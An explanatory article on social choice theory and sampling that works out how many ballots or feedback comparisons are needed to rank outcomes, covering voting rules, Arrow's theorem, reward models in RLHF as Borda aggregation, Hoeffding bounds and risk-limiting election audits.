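# How much individual feedback is needed to rank outcomes when people disagree

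## What does it mean for a group to rank states, and what counts as a ballot?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how the preferences of many people combine into one decision or ranking. Elections are its oldest subject, but it also applies whenever people compare outcomes and disagree, such as when a committee chooses between budgets, people answer a survey about public projects, or a company pays people to judge a chatbot's answers. Each person's feedback works like a ballot. Almost nobody can collect a full ballot from everyone, so we need to know how many people must answer, and how many questions each, before we can trust a ranking built from their answers.

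Such a ranking can mislead because the people who answered differ from those who did not, because the population has no single ranking, or because the ballots leave out something the ranking needs, such as how strongly people care. Collecting more ballots reduces the risk of an unlucky sample, but it cannot create a ranking that the population lacks or supply information that the ballots don't ask for. If people list only their top choice, for example, we cannot learn their second choices from even a million ballots.

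The outcomes on the list are called *states*, and m is the number of states. Voting theorists also call them "alternatives" or "candidates". The term "state" goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) defined a social state as a complete description of who owns what, who does which work and what the community does together, including "the erection of statues to famous men". Arrow built his social ranking from people's values, which include standards of fairness, rather than their tastes, which concern their own consumption. Survey writers face the same choice, because "which would you rather have?" and "which is better for the town?" can lead the same person to cast opposite ballots.

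### Ballots and voting rules

A ballot is whatever one person reports about the states. It may be a full ranking from best to worst, a single top choice, a set of approved states, a rating for each state, or one comparison ("I prefer A to B"). A full ranking contains the top choice and every pairwise comparison. A set of approved states separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones, which a ranking does not do, but it omits the order within each group. Neither ballot can therefore replace the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes.

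The *population* is everyone whose preferences count, and the *profile* is all their rankings. A *sample* is the smaller group of n people whose ballots are collected. A *voting rule* turns ballots into a winner or a group ranking. Applying the rule to the whole profile gives the group's ranking under that rule, while applying it to a sample gives an estimate of that ranking.

Four rules will do for most purposes:

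- Plurality counts first places and ignores the rest of the ballot.
- The Borda count, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a state m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last. Dividing the total by the number of voters and by m − 1 gives a Borda score between 0 and 1, which equals the state's average share of the vote in one-to-one contests with the other states.
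- Pairwise majority takes the states two at a time and places the one that more people prefer above the other. A state that beats every other state in this way is a *Condorcet winner*, after Borda's contemporary and rival, the Marquis de Condorcet.
- The single transferable vote starts from first places. If no state has a majority, the count eliminates the state with the fewest, passes its ballots to the next remaining choice on each, and repeats. With one winner, its other names include instant runoff and ranked-choice voting.

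### One hundred people, three winners

Suppose a group of 100 people must rank three states. Forty rank them A, B, C; 35 rank them C, B, A; and 25 rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | A | B | C | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 40 | 25 | 35 | A, C, B |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B, C, A |
| Borda (points) | 80 | 125 | 95 | B, C, A |
| Single transferable vote (last round) | 40 | out first | 60 | C, A, B |

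B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, while C beats A by 60 to 40. Pairwise majority and the Borda count therefore both rank the states B, C, A, the reverse of the plurality ranking. Borda noticed in the eighteenth century that plurality can pick the state that loses every one-to-one contest. The single transferable vote elects C, because B is eliminated first and its 25 ballots pass to C.

With the same rankings, any of the three states could win on approval ballots, depending on how many states each person approves. If everyone approves only their favourite, A wins with 40. If everyone approves their top two, B wins with 100. If only B's supporters approve a second state, C wins with 60.

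The table counts every ballot in the population, so it has no sampling error. A survey of a much larger population with the same proportions would make each row more certain, but the rows would still conflict. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, therefore treats the choice of rule as a value judgment.

Borda and Condorcet agree here by luck, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right and plurality is wrong. In 1785 Condorcet published an example with 81 voters in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, yet B has more Borda points than A, 109 to 101. The argument for A is that no rival could defeat it in a head-to-head vote. The mathematician Donald Saari has argued for B. He observed that 33 of the 81 ballots fall into two groups in which the rankings rotate evenly (in the larger group ten people rank A, B, C, ten rank B, C, A and ten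 rank C, A, B). Each group is symmetrical between the states, so its ballots ought to cancel out, and the other 48 voters prefer B to A by 28 to 20. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule based on ranked ballots can both cancel such groups and always elect the Condorcet winner. The debate is unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which lists serious defenders on each side.

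### Arrow's theorem

Borda and Condorcet argued about particular rules, whereas Arrow wrote down properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the modern form, in which a finite number of people each rank the states, with ties allowed, and the rule must meet five conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
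- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every profile, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the group must order x and y the same way in both.

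The theorem is that with more than two states, no rule satisfies all five.

Small changes to the 100 people's rankings show how each rule can fail. Suppose the 35 people who rank C first move A from last place to second, so their ranking becomes C, A, B. Nobody has changed their mind about B and C, and 65 people still prefer B. But the Borda points are now 115 for A, 95 for C and 90 for B, so C has overtaken B, which violates independence. If the 35 changed their ballots only to push C past B, they succeeded, but they also put A, the state they like least, in first place. Pairwise majority respects independence but no longer produces an ordering, because majorities now prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Plurality also violates independence. If B's 25 supporters swap B and C in the original rankings, C overtakes A by 60 votes to 40, though no one has changed their mind about A and C.

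Arrow called his conditions value judgments and accepted that people could question them. Independence has drawn much of the criticism, because it forbids using information about third states that may well be relevant. Unrestricted domain is also more than some problems need. The original 100 rankings fit on a line from A through B to C, with each person liking states less the further they lie from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, pairwise majority always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite on top. The result also holds for these 100 voters, because no pairwise vote is tied. The altered ballots, which rank C first, A second and B third, do not fit that line.

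Ballots that carry more information than a ranking can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If people grade each state and the group ranks states by their median grade, all five conditions hold in a version rewritten for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left this possibility out. But grading requires "good" to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. Where people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, a similar impossibility result applies.

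Group rankings can still be meaningful, but "the socially preferred ranking" is undefined until someone picks a rule. It then means the ranking that the rule would produce from the whole population's profile, and a claim of 95% confidence applies only to that ranking. Two people who use different rules can each be 95% confident, both be right, and disagree about which state is best. This problem goes away only when there are two states, because all four rules above then reduce to the same head count.

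### Feedback as a partial ballot

The same vocabulary applies to feedback that few people would call voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model towards outputs that people favour in comparisons, an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. That pick is a ballot with a single comparison. Developers then fit a numerical score to each response so that differences in score predict the picks. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when annotators really disagree, this fitting step becomes a way of aggregating preferences rather than plain estimation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the loss function, the formula that the fitting minimises, a "hidden ballot box".

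Scores learned from comparisons usually rank states by Borda's rule. The standard method fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers y to z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. Suppose comparisons are unlimited, the list of states is fixed and each state may take any score. At the best fit, no small change to any one score reduces the loss. For this loss function, that happens exactly when each state's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher r always means a higher predicted average, so ranking states by r gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

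For the original 100 people, if every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.61 for B, 0.20 for C and 0 for A. The fitted model predicts that 65% prefer B to A (actual 60%), 60% prefer B to C (actual 65%) and 55% prefer C to A (actual 60%). Each prediction is off by about five points, but the average share preferring each state to the other two is exactly right, at 62.5% for B, 47.5% for C and 40% for A.

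Many developers collect several judgments on a pair and keep only the majority's verdict before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks states by how many majority contests they win. On the altered profile, where 35 people rank C, A, B, the raw comparisons would put A first, whereas the majority verdicts would leave all three states tied with one win each. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design loss functions to match different voting rules, so that developers can choose the rule on purpose.

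Feedback data differs from an election in ways that affect how much feedback is enough. An election typically has a short, fixed list of candidates and a known set of voters, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks the whole list. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that in feedback data, each evaluator sees only a few of the alternatives, each alternative reaches only a few of the evaluators, and there is no guarantee of who judges what. The evaluators also may not represent the wider population. Suppose that of the original 100 people, only the 40 who prefer A to C are asked to compare the two. The data will then show unanimous support for A, even though the population prefers C by 60 to 40.

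New states also keep appearing. A language model can produce a virtually unlimited number of responses, so the people who train it need a function that scores responses no one has judged, whereas an election only needs a winner from the list. Dai and Fleisig split the task into extending preferences to new outputs and combining the preferences of people who disagree, and found that research on RLHF had dealt almost entirely with extension. The two interact because a Borda score averages over whatever pool of responses was compared. If a pool contains one A, one C and eight paraphrases of B, and a comparison between equivalent responses counts as half a win, C scores 0.39 and A scores 0.41. A now ranks above C because the model produced B more often, although no one's opinion has changed and 60 of the 100 people still prefer C to A.

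Collecting feedback of this kind involves choosing two quantities, while an election involves only one. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) considers separately how many comparisons to ask of each person and how many people are enough if they are drawn at random from an unknown population. A thousand comparisons from one person and one comparison from each of a thousand people give datasets of the same size, but only the second can show how the population divides.

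## How many people must be asked to learn which of two states most prefer?

With only two states, A and B, the choice of voting rule no longer matters. Unless the population splits exactly in half, a majority prefers one state, and a large enough random sample will probably show which. The sample size needed depends mainly on the lead γ, which is the majority's share minus one half. If 55% prefer A, γ is 0.05. "Random" here means that everyone is equally likely to be asked and everyone asked answers, which real surveys rarely achieve.

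### From the lead to the number of people

Suppose a share p = ½ + γ of the population prefers A. We pick n people at random, ask each of them which state they prefer, and go with the majority. If we count a tie as a mistake, we are wrong when half the sample or fewer choose A. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that bounds the probability of this error.

1. Score each person p − 1 if they choose A and p if they choose B. These scores average zero across the population, and the sample majority is wrong only if the sample's total score D is at least nγ.
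2. For any positive number s, D reaches nγ exactly when e^(sD) reaches e^(snγ). A positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level (Markov's inequality). The chance of a mistake is therefore at most the average of e^(sD) divided by e^(snγ).
3. Because we pick people independently, the average of e^(sD) is a product of n identical factors, one per person. Each score lies in an interval of width 1, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is then at most e^(s²/8).
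4. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snγ). We may choose s freely, and s = 4γ makes this smallest, which leaves exp(−2nγ²).

Setting exp(−2nγ²) equal to the accepted error probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²).

da Silveira and Smid (2020), in *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin*, use the same formula to decide which way a coin is biased, which is the same problem with tosses in place of people.

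| Split | Lead γ | Hoeffding, 95% confidence | Hoeffding, 99% confidence | Normal approximation, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 0.20 | 38 | 58 | 15 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.10 | 150 | 231 | 65 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.05 | 600 | 922 | 268 |
| 52 to 48 | 0.02 | 3,745 | 5,757 | 1,689 |
| 51 to 49 | 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 | 6,762 |

The last column comes from treating the sample share as normally distributed around p, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). For 95% confidence that the sample share is above one half, the lead γ must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which requires n = 1.645² × p(1 − p)/γ². For a 55 to 45 split, that is about 270 people, less than half of Hoeffding's 600.

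The two figures differ because Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for every sample size and every split, while the bell curve estimates the actual chance of error. With 270 people and a 55 to 45 split, Hoeffding's bound is 26%, but the actual chance is about 5%. With 600 people, the bound is 5% and the actual chance is about 0.7%. The gap between the sample sizes narrows proportionally as we demand more certainty. At an error probability of one in a million, the formulas give about 2,760 and 2,240 people. The normal figure is better for planning a survey of two states. Hoeffding's is useful in proofs, and when a mistake would be serious enough to justify a safety margin.

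Both formulas divide by γ², so halving the lead quadruples the number of people needed. The typical sampling error of a share near one half is about 1/(2√n), or three percentage points for 270 people, and halving it requires asking four times as many. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra people because δ enters only through a logarithm. Going from 95% to 99% raises Hoeffding's number by 54%.

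### Why population size hardly matters

Neither formula contains the size of the population, N. If 55% of people prefer A, a randomly chosen person prefers A with probability 0.55 whether there are ten thousand people or a hundred million.

Population size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of the population. Surveys normally don't ask the same person twice, so each answer leaves fewer people whose views are unknown. This multiplies the variance of the sample share by (N − n)/(N − 1), the *finite-population correction*. If the normal formula gives n₀ people for an unlimited population, a population of N needs about n₀/(1 + (n₀ − 1)/N). For a 55 to 45 split, the required sample falls from 268 people to 261 in a town of 10,000, 212 in a village of 1,000 and 73 in a club of 100. Serfling (1974) proved that Hoeffding-type bounds tighten in a similar way as the sampled fraction n/N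 grows.

Simulations of election audits show both effects. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, estimated how many paper ballots officials must sample for a 90% chance of confirming a correct result without a second round. When the two candidates' shares differed by five points, officials needed about 7,000 ballots whether the contest had 100,000, one million or ten million votes. When the shares differed by one point, they needed about 166,000 ballots out of ten million and 142,000 out of one million. The sample was much smaller only in the contest of 100,000 votes, where it was about 62,000 ballots, still more than half of the total.

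### Why no method escapes the square

A method cleverer than a head count might need fewer people, but it would still need many more when the lead is small. Suppose we know that the split is 55 to 45 but not which state is ahead. Each answer for A multiplies the odds that A leads by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each answer for B divides them by the same amount. If A does lead, 100 answers will include on average 55 for A and 45 for B. The 45 for B cancel 45 of those for A, which leaves ten to move the odds. Halving the lead roughly halves both the strength of each answer as evidence and the number left after cancelling, so it takes about four times as many answers to reach the same odds.

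In logarithms, the average gain per answer is 2γ × ln((½ + γ)/(½ − γ)), which is close to 8γ² when the lead is small. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possible coins, a measure of how easily we can use data to tell two distributions apart. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states that it adds up over independent observations. A method that is right with probability 1 − δ whichever state leads needs an average total gain of at least (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ). At δ = 0.05 that is 2.65, and a 55 to 45 split supplies 0.02 per answer, so every such method needs at least 132 answers on average. This limit also covers methods where we decide when to stop as the answers come in. If we fix the number of people in advance, the head count is the best method, because the odds always favour the state with more answers.

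Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018) state in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* that finding the winner between two candidates takes a number of ballots that grows at least as fast as ln(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the margin of victory. With two states, ε equals γ, because changing a fraction γ of the ballots turns a win into a tie. The margin is squared because the shares in a close two-way contest are always near one half. According to *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025), telling apart two coins with heads probabilities a and b takes at least on the order of min(a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b)/(b − a)² tosses. By that bound, separating 50% from 51% takes about 49 times as many tosses as separating 1% from 2%.

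Outside information about the population can reduce the number of people we must ask. Suppose we know that the population consists of two equal groups, and that 90% of one group and 20% of the other prefer A, which makes 55% overall. If we sample the same number from each group, we no longer risk picking too many people from one of them by chance. This cuts the variance of the estimate by about half, so about 135 people give the same accuracy as 268 picked without regard to group. But people within each group still disagree, so halving the lead still quadruples the number we must ask.

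### Stopping early

A fixed sample of 268 people is about twice the theoretical minimum of 132, because people are still asked after the answer has become clear. Stopping as soon as one state is 15 answers ahead removes most of the excess. If the true split is 55 to 45, this rule gives the wrong state with probability 1/(1 + (55/45)^15), or 4.7%, and uses 136 answers on average. It is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

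Repeating an ordinary fixed-sample test as responses arrive makes a false finding more likely, because each look is another chance for random variation to cross the significance threshold. Suppose the population is evenly split and a researcher uses a standard two-sided test with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a majority. If the researcher checks the data five times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and a researcher who keeps looking indefinitely will eventually declare a false majority. A valid sequential method uses a stricter threshold, set in advance to account for every look.

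The rule of 15 assumes a lead of at least five points. If the split is 51 to 49, the rule picks the wrong state 35% of the time. Usually nobody knows the lead beforehand, and measuring it with a pilot survey doesn't save effort. Dey and Narahari (2018) proved in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* that estimating the margin to within ε also takes a number of ballots that grows as 1/ε².

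da Silveira and Smid solved the problem of the unknown lead with a series of rounds. The first round looks for a lead of ½, the second for ¼, the third for ⅛, and so on. Each round uses new answers and stops the process only if the sample share is at least that far from one half. Round i may use up a fraction 6/(π²i²) of the total error allowance δ, and these fractions add up to one, so the overall error stays below δ however many rounds it takes. In theory the cost of not knowing the lead is tiny, an extra term that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/γ. In practice it can be large. At 95% confidence the first five rounds use 7, 40, 183, 803 and 3,437 answers. With a 55 to 45 split most runs reach the fifth round, for a total of nearly 4,500 answers, because the method throws away the earlier rounds and checks only at a few widely spaced points.

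### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Election officials use sequential tests to check whether the reported winner really won. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. The *risk limit* α is the largest chance that the audit fails to catch a wrong result. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a version with a 10% risk limit that needs only a calculator. Suppose the reported winner has 60% of the valid votes. The auditors use 59% to allow for a small error in that figure, and proceed as follows.

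1. Start with a running score T = 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from all the ballots cast, and put it back afterwards.
3. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, multiply T by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18.
4. If it shows a valid vote for anyone else, multiply T by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82. If it shows no valid vote, leave T alone.
5. If T is above 9.9, stop and confirm the result. If T is below 0.011, count all the ballots by hand. Otherwise draw another ballot.

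If the first 14 ballots are all for the winner, T reaches 10.15 and the audit ends. A more typical sample of 120 ballots, with 72 for the winner, would bring T to about 10.9.

The auditors can check T after every ballot because it behaves like a gambler's stake. If the election was a tie, the multipliers 1.18 and 0.82 are equally likely and average 1, so the bet is fair. If the reported winner lost, the bet is worse than fair. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten dollars, no matter when they stop.

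The number of ballots that must be checked depends on how close the election was. Lindeman and Stark expect to check 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55% and 3,860 if it is 52%. The number of votes cast has little effect. They calculated that checking about 97 ballots could confirm Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where he had 61.1% of the vote and 13.7 million people voted.

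Audit researchers measure closeness by the gap m between the two candidates' shares, which is twice the lead. Ottoboni and colleagues give the average number of ballots as roughly 2 ln(1/α)/m². Substituting m = 2γ gives ln(1/α)/(2γ²), the same formula that Hoeffding's inequality gave for a fixed sample. For a 55 to 45 result and a 5% risk limit, this is 600 ballots. An audit requires more than the 136 answers of the rule of 15 because it must rule out a tie and every narrow defeat, whereas the rule of 15 only had to distinguish a five-point lead for A from a five-point lead for B. The 600 is an average, and Ottoboni and colleagues advise starting with two to four times as many ballots for a 90% chance of finishing in one round.

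State-level estimates for BRAVO, which *PROVIDENCE* (2022) calls the most popular audit of this type, show the number of draws rising almost exactly with the inverse square of the gap. In *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), Alabama, with a gap of 28.75 points, needs 181 draws, while Florida, with a gap of 1.24 points, needs 96,608. Florida therefore needs 534 times as many draws for a gap 23 times smaller. The ATHENA method needs about half as many draws as BRAVO in both states, partly because officials fetch ballots in large batches and so don't need a test that lets them stop after each one.

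Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026 (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Officials draw a random list of batches, hand-count the ballots, calculate the risk, then stop or draw more. This is the same loop as above, with batches in place of single ballots (Texas Secretary of State, 2026, *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits*). One of the audited contests was a Senate race with roughly ten million votes and a 12-point margin. For that margin, Ottoboni and colleagues' formula gives an average of about 420 ballots at a 5% risk limit.

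Critics of the Texas audit complained that it looks at only a fraction of the votes and called for a full hand count. A small fraction is not a weakness if the sample is random. One critic also demanded complete records of who had held the ballots, and the statisticians partly agree. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater". A full hand count would have the same problem, because it would count the altered ballots too.

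Some audits avoid this squared growth by using information that a survey lacks. If the voting machines recorded how they read each ballot, auditors can compare those records with the paper. They then look for machine errors, which should be rare, instead of estimating the candidates' shares. Lindeman and Stark's version with a 10% risk limit can stop after 4.8/m ballots if it finds no errors, so halving the gap only doubles the number of ballots. In Merced County, California, auditors confirmed the result of a 2011 mayoral race with a gap of 2.7% by checking 198 of 7,120 ballots. But this method only works once every ballot has been counted, so it cannot replace a survey.

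### Near-ties

Close contests require the largest samples. For a split of 50.1% to 49.9%, Hoeffding's formula gives a sample size of 1.5 million people. Bhattacharyya and Dey point out that if a single vote separates the two states, every vote must be counted, because a sample might miss that one.

It often isn't worth asking enough people to settle a close contest. If 50.5% of people prefer A and we choose B, we satisfy one percentage point fewer people than we could have. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* distinguishes between identifying the best option and choosing one that is not much worse than the best. When the contest is close, the second goal requires asking far fewer people. If we ask 270 people, the chance of choosing wrongly approaches one half as the lead shrinks, but the harm from a wrong choice shrinks too. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of at most about one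 percentage point of the population, whatever the true split. The worst case is a split of about 52.3 to 47.7, where the sample is wrong 23% of the time and each wrong choice satisfies 4.6 percentage points fewer people.

It is therefore sensible to start a survey by choosing the smallest lead worth detecting. If a lead below two points would not matter in practice, setting γ = 0.02 in the normal formula gives a sample of about 1,700 people. If the true lead is at least two points, the majority in the sample will prefer the right state with 95% confidence. If the true lead is smaller, the majority in the sample may well prefer the wrong state, but the loss is under four percentage points of the population. If the sample is almost evenly split, the result can accurately be reported as too close to call.

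This reasoning fails when who wins matters in itself. A candidate who wins by one vote gets the whole office, and the losing side is entitled to know that the count was right, so election law provides for recounts that a survey designer would consider wasteful. The reasoning also fails if the minority cares much more than the majority, because the two outcomes can then differ greatly in welfare despite a 50.5 to 49.5 split.

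## How many ballots are needed to find the top state among many?

With two states, we can work out how many people to ask from the lead alone. Ten states form 45 pairs, and which pairs matter depends on the voting rule. Bhattacharyya and Dey therefore measure closeness by the margin of victory ε, the smallest fraction of all ballots that must change to change the winner. They assume that everyone in the population has a full ranking of the m states. We draw n people at random, apply the voting rule to their rankings and report the winner. Bhattacharyya and Dey ask how large n must be for us to name the population's winner with probability at least 1 − δ when the margin is at least ε.

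The same population can have a wide margin under one rule and a narrow one under another. One case is a large population with the proportions of the earlier example, where 40% rank the states A > B > C, 35% rank them C > B > A, and 25% rank them B > C > A. The last column of the table uses the normal approximation.

| Rule | Winner | Smallest change that produces a tie | ε | Ballots for 95% confidence |
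|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 2.5% switch their first choice from A to C | 0.025 | about 810 |
| Single transferable vote | C | 5% switch their first choice from C to B, so that C may go out first | 0.05 | about 170 |
| Borda | B | 10% switch from A, B, C to C, A, B | 0.10 | about 35 |

Finding the plurality winner takes more than twenty times as many ballots as finding the Borda winner, although the people and their opinions are the same.

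### Why we have to assume a margin

A sample can miss a single decisive ballot even with two states, and the problem can be worse with several states and several rounds of counting. In *Sampling Winners in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024), Iceland, Kahng and Saber constructed a single-transferable-vote election with eight voters and four states, in which each state starts with two first-place votes and alphabetical order breaks ties. Leaving out any one ballot changes the winner, so a survey of seven of the eight voters always picks the wrong winner. The same happens in arbitrarily large elections that repeat these eight ballots.

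Guaranteeing the correct top state takes many ballots even when the result is lopsided. Suppose 70% of a million voters put the same state first. Iceland and colleagues' bound for a guaranteed correct answer is 600,001 ballots, because a smaller sample might include all 300,000 of the other voters and at most 300,000 of the majority. A random sample of 38 ballots is enough for 95% confidence.

We can also drop the assumption and accept a weaker answer. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Fishing out Winners from Vote Streams*, define an *ε-winner* as a state that could have won if at most a fraction ε of the ballots had been different. If the true margin is larger than ε, only the real winner qualifies. If it is smaller, several states may qualify, and any of them counts as correct. The same sample sizes are enough to find an ε-winner, so ε can replace the smallest lead worth detecting from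 the two-state case.

### The bounds for each rule

The table gives Bhattacharyya and Dey's results up to constant factors. Maximin picks the state whose worst head-to-head result is the best.

| Rule | Ballots that are enough | Ballots that every method needs | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log(1/δ)/ε² | log(1/δ)/ε² | Yes |
| Borda, approval, maximin | log(m/δ)/ε² | log(m/δ)/ε² | Yes |
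| Copeland | log³(m/δ)/ε² | log(m/δ)/ε² | No |
| Single transferable vote | m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² | log(1/δ)/ε² | No |

As with two states, every entry contains 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the population. The rules differ only in how their entries depend on the number of states.

The third column combines two arguments. One is the limit for two states, which applies here because every rule in the table can reproduce a head count between two states. The other, which explains the log m, uses m possible populations. In the first population, people rank the states at random, except that a share (1 + ε)/2 of them, slightly more than half, place state 1 in the top half of their ballot. In the second, state 2 has this advantage, and so on. Finding the winner means working out which of the m populations we are sampling from. That takes about ln m units of information, and each ballot supplies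 at most ε² units, measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that set the limit for two states. So we need on the order of log m/ε² ballots, whatever method we use to analyse them.

### The Borda winner, step by step

We can calculate an explicit sample size for the Borda count. Suppose the top state's Borda score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds every other state's by at least g.

1. Each ballot gives each state a score between 0 and 1, and the state's average over the sample is our estimate of its Borda score.
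2. If every estimate is within g/2 of the truth, the top state cannot fall far enough, and no rival can rise far enough, for the two to change places.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one particular estimate is off by g/2 or more, in either direction, is at most 2 exp(−ng²/2).
4. The chance that at least one of the m estimates is off by that much is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2m exp(−ng²/2).

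Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = (2/g²) ln(2m/δ).

| States | g = 0.2 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 1,199 | 4,794 |
| 100 | 415 | 1,659 | 6,636 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,120 | 8,478 |

These figures are for 95% confidence. Going from 10 states to 1,000 raises the number of ballots needed by only 77%, because that number grows with the logarithm of m. Halving g quadruples the number of ballots needed.

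Like Hoeffding's bound for two states, the formula can give more ballots than necessary, because it covers the case where people place a state only first or last. If the rankings are close to random apart from the leader's advantage of 0.1, the normal approximation gives about 150 ballots for 10 states and 250 for 1,000.

A long list of states is still a problem, because it usually makes g small. A thousand scores have to fit between 0 and 1, so neighbours in the ranking are on average less than 0.001 apart. If the top two differ by 0.001, the formula gives 21 million ballots, which is rarely worth collecting. With 2,120 ballots we can be 95% confident of picking a state whose Borda score is within 0.1 of the best, even if we can't tell which state is the best.

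The margin ε lies between half the score lead, g/2, and the full lead, g. Changing one ballot can at most move the leader from first to last and a rival from last to first. This closes the gap by two points on the 0-to-1 scale, so at least a fraction g/2 of the ballots must change. Changing a fraction g is enough, because taking a ballot that ranks the leader above the rival and putting the rival first and the leader last always closes the gap by at least one point. In the example with A, B and C, g is 0.15 and ε is 0.10. If we know only that the margin is at least ε, we can safely use ε in place of g in the formula.

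### Why plurality escapes the log m

The Borda calculation adds up m chances of error because all m estimates can fluctuate by similar amounts. This is not the case under plurality, where each ballot names one state and the shares therefore add up to 100%. If there are many states, most must have small shares, and small shares have small sampling errors. If a state has 1% support, its share in a sample of 1,000 will almost always be between 0% and 2%.

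In one contest, two states have 55% and 45% support. In another, the leader has 20% and eight rivals have 10% each. The leader is ten points ahead in both, but with 268 ballots, the chance of naming the wrong winner is 5% in the first contest and only about 1% in the second. Eight rivals could overtake the leader by luck in the second contest, but each is far less likely to do so than the single rival in the first.

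Dey, Kar and Sanyal (2022), in *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections*, state that (3/ε²) ln(2/δ) ballots are enough for plurality. For a margin of 5% (ε = 0.05) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 4,430 ballots, regardless of the number of states.

If each person approves exactly k states, the shares add up to k instead of 1, so more states can have large shares that fluctuate. Bhattacharyya and Dey's bound for this rule is of order log(k/δ)/ε². It matches the plurality bound when k is 1 and the Borda bound when people approve a fixed proportion of the states.

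Plurality needed by far the most ballots in the first table, even though its bound has no log m, because its margin was only a quarter of Borda's. With a modest number of states, the margin matters much more than the logarithm, so the missing log m doesn't make plurality the better rule to survey.

### Copeland and the single transferable vote

The Copeland rule counts how many one-to-one contests each state wins, and a single changed ballot can affect many contests at once. The overall margin can therefore be larger than the margins of the contests it depends on. Lirong Xia proved in 2012 that these contest margins can be smaller by a factor of at most about log m. Bhattacharyya and Dey estimate every contest to that finer precision, which multiplies the sample size by log² m.

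The single transferable vote has the worst bound in the table. The tallies that matter in a round depend on which states have already been eliminated, and we don't know the order of elimination in advance. The proof therefore covers the first-place tallies for all of the roughly 2^m possible sets of surviving states, which adds a factor of about m, the logarithm of 2^m. The total margin may also be spread over as many as m − 1 rounds, so each tally must be accurate to about ε/m, which adds a factor of m². But the lower bound for this rule doesn't grow with m, and Bhattacharyya and Dey don't close the gap between the two bounds.

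### What happens with real ranked ballots

Some ranked-choice elections publish every ballot, so researchers can draw samples and compare each sample's winner with the actual winner. Iceland and colleagues did this for 275 elections in 12 collections, including council elections in Glasgow and Berkeley and elections to the Alaska House of Representatives. The elections had 2 to 15 candidates and 143 to 39,401 votes. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples from each election at each of several sizes, from 5% of the ballots upwards. Many voters had ranked only some of the candidates, so the researchers completed each of these ballots by copying the next choice from a randomly chosen voter whose ballot began the same way.

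They then applied nine voting rules to each sample to see which best predicted the winner of the full ranked-choice count. On average, the single transferable vote was one of the best predictors of its own result, even in the 5% samples, and its accuracy rose with sample size. Copeland and a rule equivalent to maximin did nearly as well. These averages showed nothing like the eight-voter example, where the samples were always wrong.

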